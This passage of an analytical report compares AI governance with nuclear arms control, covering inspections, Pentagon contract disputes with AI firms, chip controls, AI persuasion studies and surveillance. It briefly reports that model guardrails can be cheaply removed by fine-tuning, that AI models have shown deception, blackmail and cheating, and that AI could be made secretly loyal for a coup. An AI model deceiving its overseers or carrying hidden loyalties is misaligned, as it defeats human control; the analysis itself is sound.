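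Bookkeeping works only for material that inspectors know about. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. A state can also expel the inspectors, as North Korea did in 2002, or stop cooperating with them, as Iran has since the bombing. Safeguards can give other governments warning, but they cannot stop a state that has decided to build a weapon.

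### Whether power programmes lead to bombs

In 1957 the CIA thought that a country with fairly large reactors and processing plants would need "only relatively little investment" to start a weapons programme, according to a report quoted in Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception*. Far fewer countries have started one than that estimate might suggest, and researchers disagree about how much civil technology encourages them to do so.

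Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that countries that received civil nuclear help from abroad were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced security threats. India is the standard example, since the plutonium for its 1974 test came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Nicholas Miller argued in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that the link is overstated. A power programme gives a country more technical ability, but it draws attention, which makes a secret weapons programme easier to discover. It also gives the country more to lose from sanctions, because its power stations may depend on foreign fuel and parts.

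The two findings are partly about different things. Fuhrmann counted many kinds of assistance, including research reactors and training, while Miller looked at programmes to generate electricity. A research reactor that makes plutonium and a team of trained scientists are more useful to a bomb-maker than a commercial power station running on imported fuel. Another problem for both studies is that a government may ask for civil help because it already wants a bomb. It is safest to conclude that power stations alone are a weak sign of military intent, and that enrichment and reprocessing plants deserve much more suspicion.

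### Telling uses apart and letting inspectors in

Vaynman and Volpe split the problem of dual-use technology into two dimensions. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military from civil use. It depends on whether military and civil versions look different, develop along separate paths and are deployed differently, and on how long it takes to convert one into the other. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civil economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses are highly integrated.

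Low distinguishability means a treaty needs intrusive inspections. High integration makes those inspections dangerous, because an inspector checking one weapon may learn about many other things. Vaynman and Volpe graded 24 technologies on both dimensions, some in more than one period, and compared the grades with the history of arms control.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
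| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since 1970: treaties with various kinds of checks | Warships and aircraft: treaties with limited inspections or none |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear material: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe place nuclear technology in the bottom left. This seems to contradict Klyman and Piliero's hard lines because the two pairs are looking at different parts of the industry. A power station burning imported fuel is easy to tell from a bomb factory. Vaynman and Volpe were grading the capacity to produce bomb material, and an enrichment plant looks much the same whatever its owner intends. An American official wrote in 1967 that spies could often find a nuclear plant, but that it usually took an inspection to learn what went on inside.

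Governments accepted those inspections because nuclear plants are separate from almost everything else. An inspector who spends a week at a reactor learns very little about the country's tanks, aircraft or car industry. West German officials negotiating over the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967 worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets, but raised no concern about the rest of their defences. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb. On this account, inspectors can keep civil nuclear power separate from weapons mainly because nuclear technology has so few uses.

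Satellites show how a technology's civil and military uses can become harder to separate. In the 1960s satellites did only a few jobs, and American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet one was for. By the late 1970s the same spacecraft might repair a satellite or wreck it, and both armies and businesses had come to depend on satellites. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans refused. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could create an "unacceptable risk" by disclosing information. Yet in June 1979, while the satellite talks were making no progress, the two governments signed a treaty limiting long-range missiles.

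That comparison is the best evidence, because the countries and the period are the same. The wider pattern is less certain. Only five of the technologies fall in the worst category, Vaynman and Volpe graded the technologies themselves, and a government may also reject a treaty because it expects to win the arms race.

They expect AI to join satellites and cyber weapons in the bottom right, and think efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". An inspector would need access to a military AI system's inner workings to check what it was for, and that access could reveal commercial secrets or weaknesses in other weapons. They suggest that governments regulate how states use AI instead of whether they possess it, although nobody could then respond until the harm had happened.

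Some military AI is easier to recognise. Software that guides a missile in its last seconds has no obvious use in a hospital. But a general-purpose language model can write code for the hospital's booking system, summarise intercepted messages for an intelligence agency and draft propaganda, all on the same computers. Switching between these jobs takes only a new instruction. Klyman and Piliero make the same point about a system that helps chemists find new drugs but could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

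Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, which is a little like diluting uranium but gives much weaker protection. Klyman and Piliero point out that anyone with a copy of the model can cheaply remove its guardrails with some further training, whereas turning reactor fuel into bomb material takes an enrichment plant.

### A line drawn by contract

In 2026 the Pentagon argued with two American AI companies, Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), over where to set the limits on military use. Most of the argument was about contract wording, because the technology did not separate permitted from forbidden uses.

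American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms let the military use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called the ban "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the military was using the model.

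In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons on its own and that existing law had not foreseen how much AI could do with information about Americans. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to agree. He threatened either to label it a supply chain risk, a term for suppliers that might endanger national security, or to use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label.

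OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This clause depends largely on rules that the government writes, some of them inside the Pentagon, whereas Anthropic had wanted to rule out its two uses even where they were legal. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen it, but the clauses it published do not say this plainly.

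OpenAI also relied on technical limits. It supplies its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software on them, and keeps security-cleared staff involved. It does not install models on weapons or other devices in the field, and says that this rules out fully autonomous weapons. This provides real separation, because a drone that has lost its data link cannot use a model in a distant data centre, but it does less to stop a model there from choosing targets in advance.

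Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued that OpenAI's claim about domestic surveillance was misleading. On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies, and the Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement. The Intercept (2026) still complained that the public had no proof the limits would hold.

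A later dispute showed how little outsiders can check. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, published a contract document that asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was an early draft and that it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then told Biddle to disregard the confirmation. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, can weigh the nuclear material in dispute. Two months before the document came out, OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) had supported legislation on the riskiest military uses, which would set some limits that contract negotiations could not change.

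Courts disagreed on whether Anthropic's restrictions made it dangerous. In August a federal judge in the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism. The court found that Anthropic had no back door into the military's systems, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation, made under a different law, of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing national-security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge objected that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal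 appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in late November that the court would probably agree.

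Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said in September that about 90 per cent of the department's classified work on Claude had moved to other suppliers' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that the military should never have relied on one company. Another official told Vincent that Claude, which he used at home and paid for himself, did in 20 minutes what took him four hours on government systems. This is one person's impression, and he blamed the difference on the limits of the government's platform, but it shows how close the civil and military products are.

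These were quarrels between a government and its own suppliers, so they don't show whether rival states could agree on limits. They suggest that one company's refusal is a weak barrier when its competitors sell something similar. Countries that export nuclear technology faced the same problem and dealt with it by agreeing on common rules for what they would sell.

### Chips and fissile material

Common rules among suppliers work only if buyers cannot easily get the product elsewhere. Every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and few countries can make either. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argues that AI has no equivalent. People can copy knowledge and finished models without limit, and companies often want their models to spread because they profit from it.

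The usual reply is that AI does need a scarce physical input, advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them and depends on machines from one Dutch firm, ASML. Nvidia dominates their design. Klyman and Piliero compare chips to the centrifuges and reprocessing plants that produce bomb material. They estimated in 2024 that the United States and China together controlled more than two thirds of the world's computing power for building AI models.

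Horowitz and Kahn accept that the chip supply is concentrated but doubt that it will stay concentrated or that controls can hold. Smugglers have taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. Better methods also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. If a model took 10,000 chips to train and the requirement halved every year, about 310 would be enough after five years. By contrast, physics sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb.

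| | Fissile material | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | A small number of states | A small number of companies |
| Civil and military versions | Differ in grade and form, though one can become the other | Often identical |
| Amount needed | At least several kilograms per bomb | Falls as methods improve |
| Once the product exists | Every further bomb needs more | Copying a model needs almost none, but running it does |

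Some of these objections are weaker than they seem. Nuclear controls have leaked too, and A. Q. Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to three countries, yet the controls still made bombs slower and more expensive to build. Uranium is also not especially rare, although Horowitz and Kahn imply that it is when they emphasise scarce minerals. The difficulty of enriching uranium keeps most countries from building a bomb, so chips are better compared with centrifuges than with ore.

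The last row of the table also suggests that chips matter more than the copying argument implies. Anyone can download an open model, but a government would need a great many chips to run it on the messages of fifty million people. Chip controls could therefore limit how much AI a country can use even after the model has spread.

Delay is worth less with AI, however. Horowitz and Kahn point out that even one crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position, so keeping a country just short of a bomb is a real success. The value of AI rises more gradually. In late 2026 the best downloadable models were only some months behind the leading ones and were good enough for much military and commercial work. The main holders of computing power are also rivals. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading, but a similar system for chips would need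 help from China, the main target of the American controls.

Even a perfect system of chip controls would not separate civil AI from military AI. An inspector who found 50,000 chips in a data centre could tell that the owner was able to run powerful models, but not whether the owner was using them to design medicines or plan air strikes. To find out, the inspector would have to see what the models were doing, and the owner would have good reasons to refuse.

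## The claim that AI could produce, persuade and coerce at once

AI's many uses make it hard to inspect, and they also lead some people to expect that it will give its owner unusually broad power. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of copies of one AI model. Each copy would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and be able to do whatever a person can do through a computer.

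Amodei worried about four ways a government might use such a system. It could build swarms of armed drones to defeat foreign armies and follow its own citizens. It could read everybody's messages and list the people who disagree with it. It could shape people's opinions through AI companions that get to know them over years. And it could ask for strategic advice, including how to combine the other three. He also thought the technology might raise economic growth to 10 or 20 per cent a year.

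Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse, as the Soviet plotters found in August 1991. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle by replacing soldiers and officials with systems that obey whoever controls them. They worried that a head of state could openly make AI loyal to himself, or that AI could have a secret loyalty its other users do not notice. They also thought a small group might keep the strongest models to itself.

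Pruet, Makanju and two colleagues at OpenAI were more cautious in *AI and International Security* (February 2026). They interviewed senior national security experts and described how AI might affect military force, the resources behind national power, and states' understanding of their rivals. They wrote that AI could not yet change the foundations of a nation's power, either because it was not capable enough or because nobody had found the right way to use it.

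Amodei runs Anthropic, and both companies gain if governments and customers believe that AI is enormously powerful. His advice to keep chips and data centres from China would also hold back some of his competitors. However, he listed AI companies among the dangers, which he admitted was "somewhat awkward" for him. A warning can be both sincere and good for business, so the motives don't show whether the argument is right.

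### From many uses to many kinds of power

Researchers often contrast nuclear weapons, a narrow military technology, with AI, a general-purpose one. Critics of drawing lessons for AI from nuclear history commonly raise this difference as an objection. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw such lessons, and several of them make the same distinction. Hatz included only works that engaged seriously with a nuclear case, so even some researchers who find the comparison useful accept the difference. Scholars also tend to agree that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is not a specific weapon.

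But a general-purpose technology need not give its owner broad power. A power company cannot tell its customers how to vote. Most of the benefit of electricity went to the people who used it, and there were a great many of them. To get from "AI has many uses" to "AI gives its owner many kinds of power", the argument needs five premises:

1. One AI system can do many different tasks.
2. Those tasks include production, persuasion and the use of force.
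3. The owner can switch the system between them cheaply, and it does what the owner wants.
4. The owner's lead over others is large and lasts.
5. The owner has whatever else the tasks require, such as factories, troops and working institutions.

Good evidence shows that one system can do many tasks. Programmers used Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, to write software. In an experiment described below, the same model raised money for Save the Children better than professional fundraisers did. Pruet and colleagues noted that the leading models tend to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time. If that continues, whoever is first to develop one important ability will probably be first to develop several. They also allowed for "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few areas and ordinary elsewhere.

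Switching a model between tasks also takes little effort, so computing capacity is much easier to convert to other uses than a warhead. An owner can even rent the capacity out. The data and people a task requires are harder to switch. A model used for tax software needs access to phone records before it can look for dissidents, and somebody has to act on what it finds.

It is less certain that the system would do what its owner wants. Amodei wrote that AI models had shown deception, blackmail and cheating, and that training them was more an art than a science. A dictator who replaced his army with AI might therefore still be unable to count on its obedience. He would also have to trust the engineers who trained the system, because they could have made it secretly loyal to someone else.

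### More code, but not much more software

Programmers were among the first workers to use AI heavily, so gains in production should show up early in their work. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in ten months.

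AI may not explain the whole increase. He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, and compared that change with the change among coworkers whose use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two other statistical methods gave smaller effects that were not significant at the usual level, though these methods tend to understate a gain that grows with experience. The developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

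The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the engineers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, which suggests that quality did not collapse, but that measure misses many kinds of fault. The company was an unusually favourable case because it was keen on AI and set no limit on what its engineers could spend on it.

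A larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), followed the work further towards the customer. It used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table gives its estimates for developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

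| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every step. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps in four large marketplaces had generally grown since mid-2025, but total use of these apps in their first three months was no higher than it had been for earlier ones.

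Their explanation is that people still do part of the work at each stage, and that more code cannot make up for a shortage of human attention. Economists measure how well one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues estimate at only 0.25. Suppose, for illustration, that AI's contribution A and human effort H matter equally and both start at 1. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives:

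output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of AI doubles while human effort stays the same, output rises by 21 per cent. If the amount of AI grows without limit, output rises by only 26 per cent. An owner with a thousand times as much AI would produce barely more than one with ten times as much, as long as the same number of people had to check the results.

The limit rises if AI does the checking too. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Both studies cover tools only up to early 2026, and the marketplaces leave out software that businesses write for their own use. The results are good evidence that human bottlenecks have held back the gains so far, but weaker evidence about a future in which AI also does most of the humans' share of the work.

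Even with the bottlenecks, AI helps companies produce goods and services, which no arsenal does. The software company's spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, presumably because it expected the tool to pay for itself.

Production and coercion are also connected because both depend on people. A reviewer who can read only so much code slows a company down, and a soldier who won't shoot can stop a coup. The same technical progress could remove both constraints. Economists would welcome faster production, but replacing soldiers who can refuse orders would take away one of the main protections ordinary people have against their rulers.

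### Winning arguments and reaching people

AI is already better than people at changing minds in a written conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a persuader. The conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

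| Persuader | Average shift, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The expert human debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

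AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

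The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person on average and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of this persuasion wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people from the first three experiments five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. After about four and a half months, the fundraising conversations no longer affected a new decision to donate.

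A persuader also has to get people to listen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest used a normal chatbot, and one group of these then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

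The difference matters for Amodei's fear of an AI companion that slowly reshapes its user's opinions. The experiment suggests that quiet influence is weak when people mostly want help with something else. It does not rule out his scenario, because it covered one policy and lasted eight weeks, much less than the years he had in mind. A ruler who prefers open persuasion has to get citizens to take part. Suppose a government gets 5 per cent of adults to have a conversation like those in the British experiments. If the conversations worked equally well, average opinion in the country would move by about 0.6 points at first and 0.1 points some months later.

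If hidden persuasion moved 1 per cent of voters from one side to the other, the margin would change by two points, which could still decide a close vote. But campaigns have opponents, and if both sides use equally good AI, their efforts may largely cancel out. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the effects found in studies have not shown up in the real world. That is a fair challenge, though a successful covert campaign would be hard to spot.

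Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which AI persuasion could concentrate power. Rich campaigns and governments might have better models than their rivals. Or everyone might have the same models, and the companies that make them could decide which positions the models can be used to argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help a small charity compete with a large one. The outcome depends heavily on who controls access. A government that can censor its opponents and ban foreign models might have the only good persuasive model in the country, but much of that advantage would come from its police and laws.

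### Finding dissidents and punishing them

Surveillance can single out individuals, which a nuclear arsenal cannot do, and some evidence suggests that AI makes surveillance more effective. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, compared Chinese government contracts for facial-recognition systems with records of local unrest. Local authorities bought more of the technology after unrest, and unrest was later lower in places that had bought more.

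Protests might have died down anyway, so the four economists also looked at weather that brings more people onto the streets. Such weather led to fewer protests where the authorities had already bought more facial recognition, which makes it more likely that the technology itself had an effect. The companies that won the contracts went on to develop more products, including commercial ones, so in this case one technology served both control and production.

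Digital surveillance in China added to police work rather than replacing it. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), by the political scientist Xu Xu, compared Chinese counties as they introduced digital surveillance systems at different times. The systems led to more arrests of political activists and more spending on public security, while local governments provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a government that knows who its opponents are can arrest them and has less need to keep everybody content.

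A list of opponents is useful only to the extent that the government can act on it. Suppose that 500,000 of a country's 50 million adults actively oppose the government. An AI system flags 90 per cent of them and also wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. The list then contains 450,000 opponents and almost 2.5 million people who are not opponents. If the police can arrest 30,000 people a year and choose at random from the list, an opponent has a 0.92 per cent chance of being arrested that year, compared with 0.05 per cent for anyone else.

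The earlier rule for when a threat works shows whether that is enough. As in the example of the protesters, suppose a person loses 1,000 by going to prison and gains 10 by opposing the government. Giving up opposition reduces the expected loss from prison by 8.7, which is slightly less than 10, so opponents carry on. The government could deter them by hiring more police or improving the AI.

| System | People flagged | Opponent's chance of arrest | Loyal citizen's chance of arrest | Expected loss avoided by giving up |
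|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flags 5% of loyal citizens | 2,925,000 | 0.92% | 0.05% | 8.7 |
| Wrongly flags 0.5% of loyal citizens | 697,500 | 3.87% | 0.02% | 38.5 |

With fewer false alarms, the same number of arrests frightens opponents more than four times as much. Better AI can therefore partly substitute for a larger police force, even without armed robots. But the example assumes that officers carry out the arrests and courts keep people in prison, and the list is useless if they refuse.

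Surveillance has not prevented sudden mass protests either. In November 2022, crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and other Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid restrictions despite the cameras. Police later traced some of the protesters through their phones, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. A system that identifies people after a protest works best against small numbers, because a government can't easily arrest everyone in a large crowd.

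This research mostly concerns cameras and databases, which are much simpler than the system Amodei described. He expects powerful AI to read a country's communications and find dissent that nobody has openly expressed. Language models can already summarise and sort large amounts of text, so the idea is plausible, but neither study tests it. There is even less evidence about force. Amodei noted that the drones fighting in Ukraine were not yet fully autonomous when he wrote. A ruler who wanted to put down a revolt with machines alone would need enough of them to hold a city, factories to build them and crews to repair them.

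### How long a lead lasts

Owning a broad technology brings little power over others if they soon have it too. Michael Horowitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that being first with AI may bring only a limited advantage, because commercial technology spreads easily. He expected a longer lead where the military develops something with no civilian equivalent.

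The evidence on AI use fits his argument. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise code written by AI and applied it to the work of 170,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States, giving the country what they called a "modest and shrinking lead" over others. The persuasion experiments used models from four competing American companies, so no single firm had a monopoly on the ability to persuade.

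Amodei answers that AI can help build its own successor. The leader in AI might then pull further ahead of its rivals, and no country could defend itself against the leader's drones or hackers without comparable AI. He wrote that Anthropic's AI was already speeding up the company's research. The software studies give some reason for doubt, since faster coding led to only slightly more finished work while people remained in the process. They do not refute him, because he predicts that AI will eventually do the whole job.

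The value of a lead also depends on how abilities grow. Pruet and colleagues contrast gradual improvement with sudden jumps. One country's AI might score 100 on some scale of ability and its rival's 90. If every extra point helps a little, the leader's AI does most jobs slightly better. But if an AI needs a score of 95 to run a research programme without human help, only the leader's can do it, and a six-month lead could matter a great deal.

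A government does not need better AI than other countries to repress its own people with it. Amodei pointed out that several equally matched powers could each use AI against their own people, who would have nothing comparable to defend themselves with. A government could buy a foreign model a year out of date and still be far ahead of its citizens if it kept the data and the computers to itself. The rapid spread of AI would weaken one country's advantage over the others but might help many governments control their own populations.

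### Slow adoption

Even a technology that everyone can buy may take decades to change how people work. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe compared AI with electricity, which affected armies and navies in many ways, from communications to the aiming of guns. These effects came slowly, because electricity had to spread through industry and the armed forces had to learn how to use it. Ding and Dafoe concluded that general-purpose technologies favour countries whose armed forces are closely connected to a strong civilian industry. On this view, the military power a country gets from AI depends partly on its wider economy, so acquiring the technology isn't enough.

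Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use those products, and they expect habits, organisations and rules to slow the last step. For example, factory owners who just replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners rearranged their factories around many small motors.

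Similarly, starting to use AI raised developers' output at the software company by about 44 per cent in code collections created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. The national security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed often thought that adoption would determine how much AI mattered. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, compared an institution that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

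But AI could spread faster than electricity did. It runs on computers and networks that people already have, and it can write the software that connects it to older systems. Pruet and colleagues estimated that about one person in ten worldwide was using large AI models in early 2026, just over three years after the release of ChatGPT. At the software company, AI went from writing very few of the pull requests to writing about 90 per cent of them in little more than a year. A willing organisation can change that fast, but most organisations are less willing and have more to lose from mistakes.

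Slow adoption is also a better argument against sudden economic dominance than against repression. Growth of 10 or 20 per cent a year would require changes in millions of firms, including hospitals, farms and building companies. A ruler who wants to identify opponents needs to reorganise only one security service, which may already have the data, a large budget and little need to satisfy customers.

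## Whether AI escapes the limits on nuclear coercion

A government that uses AI to find its opponents at home can send police to arrest them. It has no police in other countries, so to get what it wants from another state, it must either take it or make a threat that the other government believes. Nuclear threats made for this purpose usually fail, and a government could face the same obstacles even if its AI system did thousands of jobs well.

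How many of the limits on nuclear coercion apply to AI depends on how a government uses it. The table compares two uses. One is AI-directed armed force, meaning drones and other weapons that software guides and coordinates. The other is a cut-off, in which a government stops another country from using its AI models or buying its chips. "Observed" marks something that has already happened, "forecast" something that would extend existing abilities, and "conjecture" something that would need abilities nobody has demonstrated.

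| Limit on nuclear threats | AI-directed armed force | Cutting off models or chips |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot seize the stake | Could help take territory (forecast); could defeat any army (conjecture) | Takes nothing, but can go on for years (observed) |
| Costly to carry out | Fewer dead soldiers, but still a war (forecast) | Lost sales and lost trust (observed) |
| Coercer has little at stake | Usually just as true (forecast) | Just as true, but matters less when the threat is cheap (forecast) |
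| Moral stigma | Nothing as strong as the nuclear taboo (observed) | Resentment rather than horror (observed) |
| No small steps | Any size, from one drone upwards (observed) | One model, chip or buyer at a time (observed) |

### Taking territory with AI

AI-directed force could take a province without destroying it, which a warhead cannot do. In the earlier example, the province was worth 50 to its owner and a conventional war over it would do 20 in damage to each side. The owner is better off handing it over if the attacker's chance of winning is above 60 per cent. An attacker whose AI raised this chance from 50 to 70 per cent could therefore gain the province without a fight, provided the owner understood that the odds had changed.

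It is not clear that AI would help attackers more than defenders. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon points out that using drones early helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, but also helped Ukraine hold back the Russian army. He guesses that AI will favour defenders, because attackers have to cross ground where better surveillance and targeting will expose them. If he is right, AI, like nuclear weapons, will be more useful for protecting territory than for taking it.

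Machines might make a threat of force easier to believe, since a government that loses drones does not have to answer to the families of dead soldiers. But conquest would still provoke sanctions and hostility, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine did in 2022. A country with a good design for a drone swarm would also have to manufacture the drones, train its forces to use them and make thousands of small decisions before it had a working army. Fearon therefore expects the largest military gains to go to whichever country uses AI to reorganise its defence industry, a task that depends on politics as much as on software.

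### What cut-offs have achieved

When a cut-off works, it works the way Truman's refusal of supplies worked on de Gaulle in 1945. The coercer can start small, keep going for a long time and stop when the target complies.

But a threat that is easy to carry out may not hurt very much. Suppose a government puts the chance of a nuclear attack at 1 per cent and the damage at 1,000, and the chance of an AI cut-off at 80 per cent and the damage at 30. Its expected loss is 10 from the nuclear threat and 24 from the cut-off. The threat of a cut-off could therefore make it give up a trade rule it values at 20, while the nuclear threat could not. Neither threat would make it give up the province. If the government found substitutes that halved the damage from a cut-off, its expected loss would fall to 12 and it could keep the trade rule as well.

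The most abrupt cut-off so far came on 12 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the American government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its most powerful models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, the company switched both models off for everyone, including American customers.

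This was probably not an attempt at coercion. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and its account mentions no demand on any other state. The government had not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Foreign governments therefore had nothing to concede. *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (Reiners, 2026) called the order a knee-jerk response with the only tool officials had, and argued that Washington has less self-destructive ways to pressure its allies. The Commerce Department withdrew the restrictions on 30 June after a review, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

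The order still showed how exposed other countries were. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reported that the European Union gets more than 80 per cent of its technology and 70 per cent of its cloud computing from outside, and that the United States and China control roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. But relying on American technology in general is different from relying on two models. Users could switch to Anthropic's other models or a competitor's, and the cut-off lasted only eighteen days.

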